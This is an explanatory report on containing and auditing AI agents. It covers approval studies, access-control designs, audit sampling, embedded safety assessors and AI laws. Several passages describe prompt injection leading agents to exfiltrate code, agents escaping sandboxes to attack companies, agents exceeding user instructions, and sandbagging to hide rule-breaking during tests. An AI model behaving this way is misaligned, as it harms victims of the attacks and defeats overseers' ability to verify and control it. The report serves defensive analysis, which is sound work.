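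Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous request. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People protecting their own code might do better, since the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful.

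People did much better in a smaller study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond instructions. They saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result. The actions also differed. A lounge pass is unwanted spending at worst, and some users may have been glad of it.

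Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending money and deleting things. They blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. In 81% of cases they had chosen "ask", and they then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. Letting users write the rules therefore doesn't guarantee a firm limit, and an operator who wants one has to fix some answers at "never".

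Surveys help explain these habits, though they rely on self-reporting. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most paid closer attention when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain privileges, which suggests that they would check a dangerous command less carefully if it looked ordinary.

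Experience and knowledge of the risks do not seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to examine requests less. These are associations, and heavy users may simply hear about more incidents.

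Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes an Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, users did this more than 40% of the time. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

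### Asking less often

A requirement that a person approve every action would be easy to test but would probably give little protection. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they evidently read the plans. An operator can use that attention by having people approve a plan and its limits, letting software enforce the limits, and asking for approval again only for a few serious actions.

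An approval log doesn't show whether staff checked the requests they approved, so the company can also test its reviewers, as it tests its gateway. It could insert ten fake requests a month, such as a payment to an account that doesn't match the supplier, and make sure that approving one moves no money. If staff approve more than one of the ten, the company MUST cut the number of requests it sends for approval or redesign the screen.

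Another possibility is to let a second AI model review routine actions. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The published counts give the full comparison:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic used the results to justify making automated review the default in its product, so independent replication would be valuable.

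The reviewer did worse on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers the system an improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything, but arguably a step backwards for those who review each action carefully. Anthropic does not recommend using it in place of careful human review of critical infrastructure.

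The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but by design it does not see the agent's arguments for those calls or the tools' output. This prevents the agent's persuasion and planted instructions from reaching it directly. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the process.

### Removing approvals in stages

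The Five Eyes agencies want continuous evaluation to guide each increase or reduction in an agent's independence. An operator has to define the stages of independence before the agent starts so that this requirement can be tested. The procurement agent might begin by preparing payments that a person releases. Later it could pay up to $500 on its own, and eventually up to $5,000.

Paying suppliers is part of the agent's job from the beginning, and the later stages only remove a human check, whereas a rising trust score extends the job itself.

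Each move to the next stage also needs evidence and a person responsible for it. The company could require the finance director to sign off on the move after 3,000 payments without an error, which would suggest an error rate below one in 1,000 for similar payments. But approvals are poor evidence that payments were correct if reviewers approve nearly everything. Somebody has to compare the payments with orders and delivery records afterwards. Moving back should be easier. One payment outside the rules could return the agent to the previous stage automatically, and a person could investigate later.

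### Putting a price on extra access

Stages change slowly, while the coding assistant may need more access within minutes. Elastic least privilege, an October 2026 proposal, would let software grant temporary access within limits people have set. The agent starts with a small baseline of access. Its owner sets an envelope, the most access it may hold without a policy change, and the organisation's security team sets a ceiling, a list of combinations it must never have. Extra access comes as a lease that expires and uses up part of the agent's budget, which refills over time.

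The price per minute is

ρ = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of each extra permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent keeps asking, and s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. In the paper's example, no session may combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out or change something. If the session has one of the three, s is 1.5, and if it has two, s is 3. The software that issues credentials always refuses a permission that would add the third.

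Suppose the assistant must repair a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public comments, which are untrusted, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a way to send information out, and reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that sees these rates could read first, request write access only after finding the fault, and give up both permissions when it finishes. In the paper's illustration, this uses 93 units, with write access held for six minutes. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 240.

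In a second illustration, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories before it reaches its limit. The owner then receives one request covering 22 more, which is easier to recognise as strange than 22 separate requests. When the agent tries to publish the code, the ceiling blocks it. Publishing remains blocked even after the agent's read access ends, because the agent has already read private code in that session.

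Both illustrations come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to show how the design operates, so they are not evidence that it is effective. Nobody has yet shown that agents would respond to the prices. If they didn't, the budget and ceiling would still constrain them, but only if the issuer controls every credential and tool the agent can use. The budget limits how much access an agent holds, not how much harm it does, since a secret can leak in seconds. A hijacked agent could spend the whole budget to block legitimate work, and an owner who approves requests without reading them could still release more repositories.

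### Access that can only shrink

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes that an agent's access should never grow during a task. Silverlock published the article on the blog of Cloudflare, which sells network and computing services that could host many of the model's controls. The article describes an architecture and gives no measurements.

Before a task starts, software combines an approved template for that type of work with the permissions of the person or system requesting it to set the maximum access the agent can have. A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet then removes access when specified events occur. In the article's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. When the report arrives, the system withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has closed the agent's connections to the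 processor and its support desk. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the account history to a support case, but by then the agent can't open one.

A person may approve a risky action within the original limits, but cannot widen those limits or restore what the ratchet removed. If the job needs more, someone has to authorise a new task. Afterwards, the system looks for permissions that many successful runs never used and refusals that repeatedly caused work to fail. It then proposes changes to the template, which a policy owner accepts or rejects. Silverlock warns against treating repeated refusals as proof of need, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks normal.

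The two designs fail in different circumstances:

| Situation | Elastic least privilege | Agent Access Model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs access that its owner foresaw | It gets a lease, if the budget allows | It works only if the template included the access from the start |
| The agent needs access that nobody foresaw | The owner has to change the envelope | The task stalls until someone authorises a new one |
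| The agent has read private data and tries to send it out | The ceiling blocks it, if the labels are right | The ratchet blocks it, if the policy covers that event and destination |
| A person approves without reading | The agent may get more of the envelope, but cannot pass the ceiling | A risky action may go ahead, or a template may become too broad |

The ratchet suits routine work, such as comparing ledgers each night, where a company can describe the whole job in advance. Repairing unfamiliar software is harder to describe, and a template broad enough to cover it would give the agent write access before it had found the fault. Elastic leases fit that work better if somebody can label the data and tools correctly.

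Neither design fully handles an agent that serves several people at once. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that summarises a document containing them for Alice could later reuse the summary for Bob. Silverlock leaves this as an open problem and limits the model to tasks with one fixed set of authority.

### Authority that spreads between agents

Both designs mainly control what one task may do, but an agent can also gain influence through other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, from July 2026, offers a way to look for this before deployment. It places every resource on a tree of the organisation's departments and measures how far apart two actions are:

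d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole organisation as 0. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. Suppose F is 1.75. If two resources share only the whole organisation, the distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. If they share a division one level down, it is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22.

One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate. The analysis keeps the links whose span of actions reaches a threshold, θ. An agent's effective autonomy, E(U), is then its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach through these links. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

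- For every agent U, any two different actions in E(U) are at most a chosen distance τ apart.
- The organisation has explicitly allowed every link.
- No pair of agents forms a forbidden combination of influence and authority.

The last condition covers a weakness in asking one agent to approve another's work. Suppose one agent requests a software release and also writes the evidence that a second agent reads before approving it. Each agent's permissions may look reasonable, but the requester can steer the decision. An operator who relies on agents to approve one another could use this analysis to find such pairs.

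The results depend on people drawing the tree correctly, labelling the resources, listing who can approve what, and choosing θ and τ. The paper illustrates the method with an invented company and does not test it on a real one. The method's distance measure also ignores the type of operation, so the distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero.

The theory leaves out time and conditional approvals, so despite its name, it does not measure how much an agent may do without asking. It would treat a refund agent that needs a clerk's approval the same as one that doesn't. An operator who wants OWASP's least agency would still have to separately limit how many refunds the agent may issue without approval.

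## How can an auditor establish that the limits hold, and who must prove it?

Suppose the owner of the refund agent limits it to ten refunds a day without a clerk. The company's bank, insurer and customers cannot see the agent's settings, so they have only the company's word that the limit works. An audit replaces that word with evidence. But the claim that an agent has a refund limit can mean three different things:

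- The control exists: somebody set the limit, and the software contains it.
- The control worked over a period: the software applied the limit to every refund from January to June.
- The control withstands a capable agent: an agent that looks for a way past the limit will not find one.

OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026 satisfied the first claim but failed the third, because agents got out through the package service.

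### Evidence for each claim

An auditor establishes that a control exists by reading the configuration. For the procurement agent, the auditor exports the payment gateway's settings from the running system, because a screenshot shows only what somebody chose to capture. The auditor compares the settings with the written requirement, then lists every credential that the agent and its helpers hold and looks for access that the requirement does not mention. These checks cover only the day they are done, because an employee could raise the $5,000 limit to $50,000 the next morning and restore it before the next audit.

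Showing that the control worked for six months takes a history of changes to the settings and a log that the agent cannot alter. Surapani and colleagues represent each tool call by seven elements, which also make a good checklist for a log entry:

- the chain of people and agents behind the call
- the operation
- the target
- the arguments, such as an amount
- the scope that the user delegated
- the time and session
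- the source of the content that led to the call

The source of an instruction is easy to leave out of a record, and without it an auditor can see that the agent paid a supplier but not that a line in a stranger's email prompted the payment. Surapani and colleagues also want the person whose authority the agent used to be able to contest an action afterwards. They found few documented deployments where actions are reliably traceable, limited and contestable from end to end. An auditor can test whether actions are traceable and contestable by choosing one payment and asking the responsible employee to trace and dispute it.

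Even a log that nobody can alter may be incomplete. The auditor therefore needs a second record from a source that neither the agent nor the gateway can write to. For payments, the bank statement can serve as this record. If a payment on the statement has no matching entry in the gateway's log, money has moved by another route. An auditor can likewise compare the network provider's traffic records with the agent's logged calls, or the bill for computing time with the list of authorised runs.

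A log with no refusals may mean that the agent never attempted anything forbidden, or that the check was switched off. The company can tell which by sending the gateway a forbidden request at a random time each day. The auditor should find 181 refusals of these test requests from January through June in a non-leap year.

Evidence that a control withstands a capable agent comes from adversarial testing, in which people or AI systems try to defeat the control. If the testers find nothing, the control may be strong or the testers may be weak. One way to tell is to build a copy of the system, plant ten known weaknesses in it and see how many the testers find. Their failure to find anything else is some evidence of a strong control if they find nine of the ten, but very little if they find only two. The planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, so even a score of nine may overstate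 the testers' skill.

### What certificates cover

Customers can rarely run these checks on a supplier, so they ask for a report or certificate. For online services this is usually a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls using the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of CPAs. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

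The criterion closest to an agent's privileges, CC6.3, requires a company to grant, change and remove access according to roles and responsibilities, "giving consideration to the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties". A company that gave an agent broad access without a reason would have trouble meeting it. But the company designs its own controls and describes which systems the report covers, so a supplier can have a clean report that leaves out its newest agent. Separating networks appears only among the criteria's "points of focus", and a company need not follow each of them.

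ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI across an organisation, has an annex of 38 controls. One requires the organisation to decide when its AI systems will record event logs, which they must do at least while in use. Others concern monitoring and keeping a system to its intended purpose. None deals specifically with access rights or sandboxes. Companies usually certify those under ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for information security. The organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

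AIUC-1 is a newer scheme written for agents. According to Schellman, an audit firm with a commercial interest in such work, the scheme evaluates specific deployments of agents. Resilient Cyber lists nine security requirements in the scheme, including adversarial testing, preventing unauthorised actions, enforcing access privileges and protecting the environment in which the model runs. AIUC-1's *Data & Privacy* adds separation between customers' data and limits on what the agent collects, such as restricting it to the current session.

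Resilient Cyber argues that SOC 2 covers separation between customers in the infrastructure but not in what it calls the agent's reasoning. Suppose a supplier stores two customers' files in separate databases, but one agent serves both. The agent could keep a note about the first customer's prices and use it in an answer to the second, even though the databases are still separate. A tester can check for this by giving the agent a made-up price while it works for one customer, then asking for prices as the other.

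| Scheme | What the auditor assesses | Access | Isolation | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Systems and controls that the company describes | By role, with consideration of least privilege | Network separation as a suggestion | Not a criterion in itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | No dedicated control | No dedicated control | The organisation chooses how to verify its systems |
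| AIUC-1 | A particular agent deployment | The agent's actions and users' privileges | Customers' data and the model's environment | Required |

AIUC-1 is the best match for the three claims, but how much a certificate proves depends on the testing behind it. arc42's *AIUC-1* notes that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company. That company also sells insurance for AI agents, so it pays when a certified agent causes an insured loss, but it attracts more customers if certificates are easy to get. A buyer should ask for the test report, including which attacks the testers tried and which version of the agent they attacked.

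None of the three sets a number for an agent's limits. A buyer who wants numerical limits has to put them in the contract, or require a stated level of OWASP's AISVS and supply the values it leaves blank.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Auditors often rely on samples, and a clean sample proves less than people tend to expect. If an agent breaks a limit in a fraction p of its tasks, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent tasks is

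(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations that rate would cause in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 300 |
| 300 | About 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 |
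| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1 |

An agent that completes 300 runs without breaking a limit may never break it, but those runs can't rule out that it will do so 100 times in the next 10,000 tasks. That uncertainty may be acceptable when the limit concerns typing errors in a summary, but not when it concerns payments to strangers.

The calculation assumes that the auditor has seen every run. If the agent fails 1% of the time, a set of 300 runs will be clean about 5% of the time. A company that runs 20 such sets has a 63% chance of getting at least one clean set, and could show the auditor only that one. The auditor should fix the number of runs in advance and receive all the results, including those from abandoned tests. One violation in 300 runs raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%. After repairing the fault, the company must complete a new set of 300 clean runs before it can claim 1%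 again.

Repeating tasks also makes the sample look larger than it is. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and the agent nearly always handles a given task the same way. The test then provides little more information than running each task once, so the upper bound is nearly 10%.

Sampling is equally weak for paperwork. An auditor who checks 25 of a year's 4,000 access approvals and finds no fault can rule out only fault rates above about 11%. If the approvals are in a database, the auditor can check all 4,000 with one query. A fixed rule in software, such as the gateway's payment limit, needs no sampling either. The auditor can test it with a few requests and check the change history to see whether it stayed the same.

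Auditors have no such shortcut for an agent's own conduct, and two problems weaken even the 3/n bound. First, the runs are evidence only about the model that performed them, so a supplier that updates its model every month has to repeat the runs every month or admit that the figure is out of date.

The other problem is that an agent may recognise a test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term sandbagging for a model that intentionally underperforms or hides its abilities when it detects an evaluation. A model could hide a tendency to break rules in the same way. Suppose an agent recognises a fraction q of the test runs and always behaves well in those. Only n(1 − q) runs then reveal how it acts when it believes the work is real, so the bound becomes

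3 / (n(1 − q))

If the agent recognises 90% of 300 runs, only 30 are informative, and the bound rises to about 10%. If it recognises all of them, the runs set no bound. Since nobody can measure q exactly, an auditor cannot simply correct for it.

Testers can make a test harder for the model to detect by building it from past work and using the same tools and layout as the live system. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test. OpenAI has given several outside testers access to this reasoning because some signs might appear only there, but the method works only if the model writes down what it has detected. Tests of the barrier avoid much of this difficulty, because a network gateway treats a forbidden connection the same way whether or not the agent has detected the test.

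### METR at Anthropic

Customers of the largest AI developers depend on tests they cannot repeat, because the companies keep the most capable models and their records in-house. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they should hold no shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have workspace and company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto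 their conclusions.

A developer with the right to redact an assessment can still remove most of what a reader needs to check its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR considered open to several interpretations.

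There is some sign that the trust is reasonable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor that depended on Anthropic's approval would have had good reason to leave out the second finding.

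### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's terms for outside assessors have changed considerably in a year. In November 2025, it reviewed and approved assessors' publications before release, checking them for confidentiality and accuracy. Excerpts from its contracts show that it treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. It offered to pay every assessor, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

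In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles that OpenAI published later that month, which include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a containment flaw, because publishing an unfixed escape route would help anyone who wanted to use it. But the delay needs a deadline, or a company could prevent publication by never finishing the repair.

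OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. The table combines the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* with details from OpenAI and Apollo Research that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
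| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, in order to monitor and correct training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors to follow | Findings, under OpenAI's general rules on publication and disclosure periods |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A report on released models only, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove non-public information |

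Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, and its full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The restriction to released models matters most for containment, because internal models took part in the July attack. The board's committee will see Transluce's findings about internal models, but the customers and strangers those models could harm will not.

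In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

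These limits affect evidence that tests cannot replace. An assessor who saw only OpenAI's monitoring tool would have recorded the June alert as a working control. The failure was in how staff responded, which an assessor would find in messages and conversations.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce will partly address the lack of standards by documenting its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for such conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

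The four assignments centre on how models behave and whether monitors detect misbehaviour. Apollo, for example, will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. None of Apollo's claims is that the sandbox would contain a model that did attempt it.

### Is it too early to audit?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could verify or falsify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. If auditors rely on private evidence and personal judgement in the meantime, other researchers cannot learn from their work or correct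 it.

The argument is persuasive for claims about a model's goals or how it would behave, such as "the model will not seek power," which has no agreed test. It applies much less to claims about access and containment. Auditors can start now with claims that do have an agreed test, such as "no program in the sandbox can reach an outside address, directly or through another service," which a single successful connection would refute. EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch, reports a related point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

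If auditors start there, a developer could earn a clean audit for the claims that are easy to check, and readers could take it as a judgement on the whole system. The audit report should therefore list the claims the auditor could not test, as Apollo has promised to do for its own questions.

### What the law requires

Everything described so far is voluntary or contractual. AI companies pledged in the White House Accord, signed in 2026, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and clause 2.4 of the Key Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends the same. Neither document gives outsiders a right to inspect anything.

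California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but the law does not specify what the developer must do about that risk. A developer that promises in its framework to run high-risk tests without any route to the internet breaks the law if it runs one with such a route. The state would struggle to prove a violation if the developer had promised only "appropriate isolation".

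A law that punishes developers for breaking their promises gives them a reason to make vague ones. Competition and public criticism encourage more specific promises, because customers can compare the published frameworks. The maximum penalty for a violation is also small, at $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that these duties cover.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that fines for a first violation reach $1 million, and that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These incident reports come only after containment has failed.

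Illinois's SB 315 resembles these two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. This moves some of the burden of proof to the developer, which has to submit to an audit even if nobody suspects a violation. But if the developer's framework contains no precise limits on its agents, an annual audit against it will establish little about containment.

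The EU's AI Act goes further for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Their providers must run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. Providers must achieve these results, not just publish a plan, but the Act does not specify a sandbox or a network rule.

The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a containment requirement. It is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it must show compliance by other means. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess the risk of losing control of a model. It also asks signatories to guard against models that copy themselves out or sabotage the company's work, and lists sandboxes such as virtual machines among the measures. A signatory may use something else that achieves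 the same purpose. In most cases it must also bring in independent external evaluators. The code sets no test that a sandbox must pass, so a carelessly configured container and a well-built virtual machine could both count as sandboxes until somebody examined them.

| Law | Does it set containment requirements? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General duties to reduce risk and secure the model | The European Commission can evaluate models |
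| EU code of practice | Sandboxes, or an equivalent measure, for those who sign | Independent evaluators in most cases |
| California's SB 53 | No: developers publish a framework and must follow it | None required, though the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act | No: developers publish a framework and report incidents | The state can seek fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No: it follows the same pattern | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

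European regulators also have the strongest powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission had gained the power on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October, the same outlet reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month.

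Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. A laboratory's evaluation of an unreleased model seems to qualify. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies. The lawyers can answer that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned the escapes. The code of practice, however, expects signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development.

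The dispute matters because developers remove safeguards mainly during testing, which is when containment is most needed. If the exclusion covers a test that goes wrong, European law would apply least during that period.

Courts offer another route, but only after the damage is done, and often years later. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards made it foreseeable. The state has to prove its case, and OpenAI's own timeline, in which agents reached the internet in May and an alert came in June, is directly relevant to what the company could have foreseen. The court might also have to decide what safeguards would have been adequate, which no state legislature has done.

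All of these frontier laws apply to developers of very capable models. They do not require the company with the refund agent, or the supplier that built it, to prove that its limits hold. General law on privacy, negligence or consumer protection may apply after something goes wrong. Before that, the customer has to put the burden of proof in the contract:

1. The supplier MUST give the customer's auditor a direct export of the agent's permissions and network rules within five working days of a request.
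2. The supplier MUST keep a log of every tool call for 12 months in storage that the agent cannot change.
3. The supplier MUST repeat the agreed tests before it changes the model, and MUST hand over every result, including those from abandoned runs.
4. If the supplier cannot produce the evidence for a control, the customer MAY treat that control as absent and suspend the agent.

Unlike most of the laws, the fourth clause counts missing evidence against the supplier, much as NIST's assessors record "other than satisfied" when they cannot get enough information. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to insist on this clause, but it can still limit the access it gives the agent to its own systems. A token that the customer issues for one folder stays limited to that folder, whatever the supplier can prove.
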